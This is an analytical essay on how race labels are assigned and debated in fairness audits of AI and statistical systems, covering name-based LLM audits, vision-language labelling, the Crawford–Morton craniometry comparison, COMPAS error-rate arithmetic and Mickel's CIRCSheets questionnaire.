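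Estimates also depend on how auditors use the probabilities. When Chasalow and colleagues ran ordinary BISG on Florida's voters, giving each person the most likely label overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race can still give the wrong gap in outcomes. The method assumes that race makes no difference to outcomes among people with the same name in the same place, which comes close to ruling out the discrimination the audit is looking for. A method called BIRDiE assumes instead that names make no difference among people of the same race in the same place. This is often more plausible, but it fails if a lender treats Hispanic borrowers with Spanish surnames worse than those without. Other researchers accept that the data cannot determine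 the gap and calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data.

### First names as signals of race

Audits of language models often use invented people, so no real person's race has to be inferred. The auditor writes a job application or a medical case, changes only the name, and compares the model's answers. The design comes from a 2004 field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with the same qualifications and different names. Applicants with white-sounding names received more calls.

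Many audits of language models have since found differences of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, models gave the least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women. In another, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, models favoured names that sounded white and female.

These audits measure how a model's answer changes with a name. Because the auditor invents the applicants, none can be put in the wrong group, but a name may signal more than race. Auditors check what names signal in different ways. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening software, chose 18 names that census and voter data link strongly to Black, Hispanic or white Americans. When it had the models classify the names by race, the results matched the intended groups. This check matters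 because a model that did not connect a name with a race could pass the audit and still discriminate when an application indicated race some other way. But the check cannot show whether the model reacts to race or to something else it associates with the name.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on short biographies that differed only in the name. The candidate names came from a list of more than 136,000 first names in the voter records of six Southern states, which gives the probability that someone with a given name belongs to each group. The researchers then used a language model's numerical representations of words to pick the 200 names closest to phrases such as "Black American community" and furthest from the other groups. Because these names fit associations that language models have already learned, the test is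 sensitive to stereotypes but probably overstates how differently models treat people with ordinary names. The voter data had no column for Arab names, one of the five groups in the test, so the choice of those names depended more on the language model.

Names carry information about class and age as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites evidence that people see a name as less strongly racial if it is common among highly educated mothers of the same group. In *AgentFairBench*, four models agreed perfectly on the race the names implied. They also rated each name's familiarity from 1 to 5, and the two commercial models rated the Black-coded names least familiar, with averages of 2.37 and 2.87. A model might therefore treat an applicant worse because the name is rare in its training data. The harm to the applicant would be the same, but a developer would need a different remedy. The benchmark's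 human check was a convenience sample of ten people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the general point that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

Conclusions also change when auditors signal race in another way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Tonneau and colleagues compared several cues over 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models' answers to two groups signalled by the same cue were more alike than their answers to one group signalled by two cues. Dialect differed most from the other cues. A name audit is therefore good evidence about how a model treats names, but an auditor who wants to make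 a claim about race in general needs to show that the result holds for other cues.

### Vision-language models as labellers

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can label race in photographs far more cheaply than paid workers can. The commercial program Face++ did the same job for one of the datasets Khan and Fu compared. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used three vision-language models to label perceived race in seven million web images, a million for each of seven categories, chosen because their captions contained words linked to that category. It kept the images where all three models' labels matched the caption, and took 25,000 for each category.

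To check the results, the makers compared a classifier's labels for 648 images with those given by two people. Disagreements between the classifier and the annotators mostly involved the same groups as disagreements between the two annotators, which suggests that the classifier has learned to classify race much as the annotators do. This is evidence only about perceived race, because the check included no self-declared race. Requiring captions and models to agree probably also removed many people whom observers would find hard to classify, as FairFace's rules did.

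*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on about 2,000 FairFace photographs, balanced by race and gender. Models that write their answers one word at a time did better at classifying race than diffusion models, which refine the whole answer in several passes, but every model had trouble with the Latino and Southeast Asian categories. Two of the diffusion models had the same image-processing component and training procedure but different language components, and their wrong answers tended to name different groups. The race label a model gives a photograph can therefore depend on its language component as well as on the picture.

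The paper warns that its accuracy figures measure agreement with FairFace's annotators, not with how people identify themselves. Maluleke and colleagues found that new workers often disagreed with those annotators too, so a model's prediction that differs from a FairFace label may match the label another person would have chosen.

Photographs may not be needed where names are available. Dasanaike tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 local elected officials whose race researchers had verified. Given only a name and a city, the model was correct for 90.4% of them, compared with 88.8% for an earlier method that combined names with photographs. About 65% of the officials were white, so both figures are higher than they would be in a balanced sample. Auditors of face-recognition software often have only photographs, however, so they base their labels on the same kind of evidence that the software uses.

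## The dispute over whether audit labels repeat craniometry's error, 2019 to 2026

Some critics think more accurate race labels would not solve the problem, because the error is sorting people by race at all. Morton's skulls are their usual historical example. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) begins its chapter on classification with the skulls at the Penn Museum, then turns to the datasets that train image-recognition software. Other scholars reply that an audit cannot find discrimination without groups to compare.

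### Crawford among the skulls

Crawford's account of Morton largely follows Gould's and is partly wrong. She writes that Gould "reweighed" the skulls, though he never measured one, and she repeats his charge that Morton chose samples to suit his beliefs, which later researchers have partly refuted. These mistakes do little to weaken her comparison, because she considers bad arithmetic the lesser problem. Morton assumed that humanity consists of separate races and that skull volume shows each race's intelligence. Perfect measurements would have rested on the same assumptions, so she sees no point in asking for fairer ones.

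Crawford makes the same objection to current work on AI bias. When a system turns out to discriminate, its maker usually collects more varied data or adjusts the system until its results match across groups. She thinks this treats bias as a fault to repair when it is "a feature of classification itself".

Her most direct parallel is between IBM's face measurements and Morton's skull measurements. She writes that IBM's researchers wanted to "create categories of difference". This is true of gender, since they recorded every face as male or female, but not of race. A sentence she quotes from IBM is better evidence, because it lists race, ethnicity and culture among the things "reflected in our faces".

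UTKFace, another of Crawford's examples, does use racial categories. It labels each of its more than 20,000 pictures of faces White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others. Crawford compares this list to the classification in apartheid South Africa, which legally sorted everyone into four groups, forcibly removed Black people from their land and punished sex between races, with more than 11,500 convictions by 1980. The lists are similar, but a South African's classification decided where that person could live, while a UTKFace label affects the person pictured only if someone uses it to build a system that sorts people.

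Crawford says that Morton's work "foreshadows" the problems of AI classification, which is a claim about resemblance. *Kate Crawford's "Atlas of AI"*, a review published by the academic network HASTAC, turns this into the stronger claim that many AI practices are built on the habits of Morton's era. Neither text traces a modern dataset back to Morton's tables.

It is also unclear what Crawford would have dataset builders do. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter. Three imply that better categories or a fairer society could solve the problem, and two imply that any classification distorts what it sorts. Brown thinks Crawford most firmly defends the argument that classifying people is an exercise of power. But if every classification distorts, the objection applies equally to a register of vaccinations, and the comparison with Morton adds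 little. Crawford also relies on audits for evidence. She cites *Gender Shades* to show that commercial software failed darker-skinned women, and Buolamwini and Gebru could find this only by sorting faces by skin type and gender.

### Benthall and Haynes's dilemma

Crawford writes mostly about training data, whereas *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, addresses the labels used in fairness research. Benthall and Haynes argue that a race label records someone's place in a social order, which courts and governments have drawn and redrawn. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not "Caucasian", Blumenbach's term. In 1923 it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian man, because he was not white, even though he was Caucasian.

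The civil-rights laws of the 1960s used the same categories to protect people. Benthall and Haynes think this leaves system designers with a dilemma. If they ignore race, their systems will learn existing inequalities from the data. If they use race labels, even to correct those inequalities, they sort people into unequal categories again and encourage others to see race as a natural trait. The labels may also leak, and someone with worse intentions may use them.

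Removing labels may not prevent discrimination, as Facebook's case shows. The company let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages they engaged with, and journalists showed that landlords could use it to stop Black, Hispanic or Asian people from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook withdrew the option, but researchers later found that advertisers could still discriminate using its other targeting tools.

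There is less evidence that labels harden racial categories. Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle in which people are assigned to races, segregated and given unequal chances, and the unequal results then seem to confirm the categories. They admit this is a simplification, and they don't measure whether an audit's labels strengthen anyone's belief in natural races. Their cycle depends mostly on segregation and unequal treatment, which can both continue without any audit.

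They also recommend, more modestly, that every race label in a dataset state who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. In their view, a label records an event and is not "ground truth" about a person.

### Segregation in place of race

Benthall and Haynes propose to avoid the dilemma by having software look for segregated groups without using race labels. For each neighbourhood, the software adds up yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, social class and ancestry. It then finds the combination of facts on which neighbourhoods differ most, known as the first principal component. It scores each person on that combination and uses a threshold to divide people into groups that a fairness test can compare.

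Suppose a town has two districts. In the north, 10% of residents have dark skin, 20% are poor and 10% have foreign-born parents. In the south the figures are 70%, 60% and 10%. The districts differ by 60, 40 and 0 points, so the combination weights skin colour, poverty and parentage in those proportions:

score = 0.6 × dark skin + 0.4 × poverty + 0 × foreign-born parents

A poor resident with dark skin scores 1.0, a richer resident with dark skin 0.6, a poor resident with light skin 0.4 and everyone else 0. A threshold of 0.5 separates people by skin colour alone, while a threshold of 0.3 puts poor people with light skin in the same group as everyone with dark skin.

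Someone therefore still has to choose the facts and the threshold, much as geneticists choose the number of clusters. The method also requires data on each person's appearance, which Benthall and Haynes suggest getting from photographs, so an auditor using it to avoid racial categories would have to measure faces.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system. They suggest checking its groups against ordinary race labels, which means collecting the labels it was meant to replace. A match would show that the method captures racial inequality. They allow that a mismatch might show that it does not, but might also reveal a form of discrimination nobody had recognised, so it is hard to say what result would count against the method.

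Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but reject the proposal to replace racial categories with groups based on segregation. They argue that race affects how people are treated, so substituting something that resembles it avoids the problem. Grouping people by segregation makes sense in a study of housing but may be of little use in auditing courts or employers. People would also probably read the new groups as races, just as customers of DNA-testing companies treat genetic ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings. The objection about context seems the strongest, because an audit that used these groups could miss a lender that turned down Black applicants living in mixed neighbourhoods.

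### Perceived race as the thing to measure

Hanna and colleagues match each sense of race to the subjects it can help to study. Self-classification on a form suits statistics on disease and population, and open-ended self-identification suits research on voting. Race judged on sight suits research on racial profiling and discrimination in public places. For research on discrimination at work or in housing, they recommend race as others judge it after interacting with the person and hearing their accent or surname.

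Part of the comparison with craniometry does not apply to labels that record perceived race. Morton measured skull volume because he could not measure intelligence, and he assumed the two were linked. If a police officer stops drivers who look Black to him, his perception of their race is part of the cause of the stops. A label that records his perception captures that cause directly rather than standing in for a hidden biological race, and it would still be the right label if the driver's own answer or DNA suggested something else. Spencer argues that the federal categories also name genetic populations, but the label would be right whether or not they do.

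The argument depends on whose perception the label records. Dong and Wang point out that for gender, the relevant perception is usually that of the person who might discriminate, and they suggest asking recruiters which gender they infer from the names on résumés. Face datasets seldom collect labels this way. Strangers labelled the faces in FairFace, for example, and Khan and Fu's classifiers often disagreed about who is white. Such labels record somebody's perception, but not necessarily that of the officer or recruiter under study.

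Face-matching software works from the pixels of an image, not from a person's race, so skin tone, lighting and the contents of the training data are better candidates for what an audit should record. A perceived-race label is then once again a proxy for whatever in the picture causes the errors.

### Unequal treatment and natural rank

Morton asked how the races compared by nature, while an auditor asks whether a system treats people equally. Demographic parity, one formula auditors use, gives the same result if groups A and B swap names, so it cannot rank them. Hanna and colleagues count this as a defect, because the formula treats groups as interchangeable and ignores the history that put one above another. Their criticism is fair, but it is almost the reverse of the one against craniometry, which was faulted for ranking the races.

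However, well-intentioned researchers cannot control how later readers use their tables. Critics could use Tiedemann's figures to argue against the equality he defended. An audit that reports error rates by race also publishes a table of racial differences, which readers could misuse in the same way.

Some investigations can avoid this by examining the institution. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and others of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine jurisdictions, the systems had used data recorded while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team could establish this without comparing the software's errors by race.

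### Whose fact is the gap?

An audit's finding is also supposed to be about the system. *Gender Shades* supports this, because Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women on the same portraits fell sharply after the company changed its software. Morton, by contrast, measured the volume of skulls, which no comparable change could have altered.

But people can still read a gap as a fact about the group. Wang and colleagues concluded from the gap they found that some races' faces are inherently harder to recognise. Hanna and colleagues describe this as a common failing in research on race, in which researchers attribute the effects of racial inequality to race itself and governments then adopt policies that do not help.

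The risk is greater when an audit compares predictions with recorded outcomes, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, trained a simple model on the Broward County records to predict who would be rearrested, without giving it anyone's race. It wrongly flagged 39.7% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 15.2% of the white ones. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, t the share of those people whom the model flags, and v the share of flagged people who are rearrested. Then:

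false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

For Black defendants, t was 73.6% and v was 66.8%, which implies that p, the rearrest rate, was 52%. For white defendants, p was about 42%. If 42% of Black defendants had also been rearrested, with t and v unchanged, the model would have wrongly flagged about 27% of them. By this estimate, the difference in rearrest rates accounts for roughly half of the gap.

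A company could use this calculation to argue that much of the gap comes from the defendants. But p measures arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so groups with different rearrest rates may offend at the same rate. The audit measures the system only as far as its outcome records can be trusted, and an auditor who accepts those records without question also accepts a claim about how often members of the group offend.

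### Can self-declaration settle it?

Morton classified skulls by his "practised eye" and overruled people who had known the dead. Living people can say which group they belong to, and researchers have used their answers to test statistical estimates of race in mortgage and voter records, a check that craniometry lacked because the dead could not be asked.

Self-declared race, however, measures something different from the race a stranger perceives. Mickel cites research showing that people from Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic often answered the race question in the 2010 US census differently from how Americans would classify them by appearance. In the Dominican Republic people use "Black" to refer to Haitians, so a Dominican whom a New York police officer sees as Black may not tick that box. Changing the perceived label to match the census answer would make it worse for a study of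 policing.

Declared race can also change with circumstances. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans were more likely to change how they reported their race after events such as losing a job or going to prison. Other researchers attribute the changes to survey errors. If Saperstein and Penner are right, the label partly depends on the outcome, so comparing outcomes by race will exaggerate the gap between groups. Morton may have made the same mistake when he sorted the Egyptian skulls by race.

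### What "race" refers to when a machine discriminates

Researchers often judge whether a lender discriminates by asking whether its decision would change if the same applicant were of a different race. Hanna and colleagues report an objection from sociologists and legal scholars that race affects so much of a person's life that no two people could differ only in race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann extends this objection to audits that change the name on a résumé, arguing that they do not isolate the effect of race, though they can support an ethical judgement about how employers behave. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offer a way round the objection by treating race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which, such as a name, an experimenter can change.

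The philosopher Lily Hu asks in *What Is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* when a decision based on something correlated with race, such as an address, counts as a decision based on race. She argues that trying to isolate race's causal effects cannot answer this question. She proposes instead a "thick constructivist" account, in which social facts that go along with race in an unequal society can be part of what race is.

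This matters in practice for the North Carolina insurance study, where premiums varied only with ZIP code, age and sex. An auditor who compared drivers of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code would find no racial gap. On Hu's account, that comparison may remove part of the race discrimination the audit was meant to find, because living in a segregated neighbourhood can be part of being Black in North Carolina. But an insurer may have ordinary reasons to charge more where accidents are common. A regulator would still need a way to separate those reasons from discrimination, which a theory of race does not provide.

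Morton thought race was a property of the body that determined a person's abilities. An audit also places race inside the individual if it treats race as a single attribute that could change while everything else about the person stayed the same. It can make this mistake even if every label is correct.

### Guessing gender and guessing race

Dong and Wang argue that a guessed gender label can be illegitimate and still yield a valid measurement. They call a guess illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. In their view, such a guess is sometimes permissible, but it needs a justification, much as overriding someone's right does. They reserve "imputation" for guesses that serve only to describe a group or a system.

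Dong and Wang also distinguish two kinds of sexism, following the writer Julia Serano. One targets women and femininity, and the other targets people who depart from gender norms. Guessed labels can measure the first kind, because a catcaller or a biased recruiter also acts on a guess. They measure the second poorly and add to it by misclassifying transgender and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang would therefore allow guessed labels only where they bring benefits that reasonable alternatives, such as matching records with people's own answers, do not. They advise auditors to define exactly what they are guessing, for example gender as a recruiter perceives it from a résumé, and to report only group totals.

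The validity argument applies well to race, because many people who discriminate by race act on the race they perceive. Dong and Wang also use race to show the harm in rejecting all guessed labels as invalid, since companies and politicians attacked the CFPB's estimates to weaken anti-discrimination law. Validity still needs checking in each case, as the North Carolina premiums showed.

The argument about legitimacy applies less well to race, because it relies on people's authority over their own gender, and individuals have less say over their race. Many Native American tribes, for instance, decide membership by descent. A software guess about race is troubling instead because officials have a long record of assigning races to people in order to control them, as the US courts did to Ozawa and Thind. That history is a strong objection to a database that puts a guessed race beside every name,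 but a much weaker one to an audit that publishes a total and deletes the guesses.

People who fit no racial category, or several, are in a position similar to that of nonbinary people under binary gender labels. Mickel cites a 2022 study by Robert Wolfe, Mahzarin Banaji and Aylin Caliskan, who found that image-recognition AI tended to give multiracial people a minority label rather than a majority one. The US census once did the same with people of Black and white descent. This is good evidence that software can reproduce an old way of assigning race, though this one comes from American law and custom, not skull measurement.

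### How fairness researchers choose their categories

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), by Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs, reviewed 60 papers from the field's main conference. It found that few described how the researchers chose their racial categories, and fewer justified the choice. Some papers used two groups, such as Black and white or white and non-white, while others used several, most often Asian, Black, Hispanic and white.

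Where researchers did give reasons for their choice of categories, Abdu and colleagues sorted the reasons into five kinds, which Mickel summarises. Some researchers used whatever categories the data came with, some had an algorithm that accepted only two groups, and some followed earlier papers, as Morton had followed Blumenbach's scheme. Others appealed to scientific rigour, for example by describing which features put a person in a category, or said that the categories suited the society under study.

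The choice of scheme affects the results. Mickel's percentages imply that she tested her model on about 1,240 defendants, which is enough to recalculate the gap under each scheme. Every row of this table uses the same model predictions and shows the percentage of people wrongly flagged among those who were not rearrested.

| Groups compared | Wrongly flagged in the first group | Wrongly flagged in the second group | Gap |
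|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 39.7 | 15.2 | 24 points |
| Black and non-Black | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22 points |
| Non-white and white | 35.2 | 15.2 | 20 points |

All three schemes show a large gap, so the choice of scheme does not change the verdict. But the schemes with two groups hide the results for smaller groups. The model wrongly flagged 22.8% of Hispanic defendants, a rate that those schemes either merge into another figure or leave out.

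### Mickel's experiment and CIRCSheets

In her own experiment, Mickel trained six versions of the model, each on a different mixture of groups that a researcher could describe as "Black and white", "white and non-white" or "Black and non-Black", and tested all six on the same people. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%, and the rate at which the model wrongly flagged them ranged from 15.8% to 22.8%.

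Mickel concludes that vague categories can hide real differences in how a model performs. Her evidence for Hispanic defendants is slight. Her percentages fit a test group of 102 people, so the difference in accuracy comes down to three of them. The perfect scores she reports for Asian and Native American defendants rest on about ten people in total. A firmer result is that the two versions trained without Black defendants wrongly flagged fewer people in each of the four larger groups, as one would expect if leaving out Black defendants lowered the rearrest rate in the training data. A user could not tell from the label "non-white" whether a dataset included Black people.

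The experiment did not change anyone's label, so it cannot show what happens when people disagree about who belongs in a group. Mickel illustrates that problem with a hypothetical case in which one team labels a dataset for Australia, where "Black" refers to Aboriginal people, and another team uses it in the United States without knowing this.

Mickel's remedy is CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for the makers or users of a dataset to fill in. It asks which categories they used and why, who decided each person's race, and which society the categories are meant for. It also asks how they classified multiracial people, and what the makers and labellers knew about the people in the dataset. Mickel checked the questions with academics in sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies.

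She filled in a sheet for the COMPAS data as a demonstration. For many questions, including how the county classified Black Hispanic people, she could only write that the records did not contain the answer. She also recorded her own background as a Russian-American woman who grew up in the United States.

A completed sheet gives later users the information that Benthall and Haynes wanted attached to each label, or shows that it is missing. It cannot show that the labels are right, and Mickel warns that it will do little good if people treat it as a formality.
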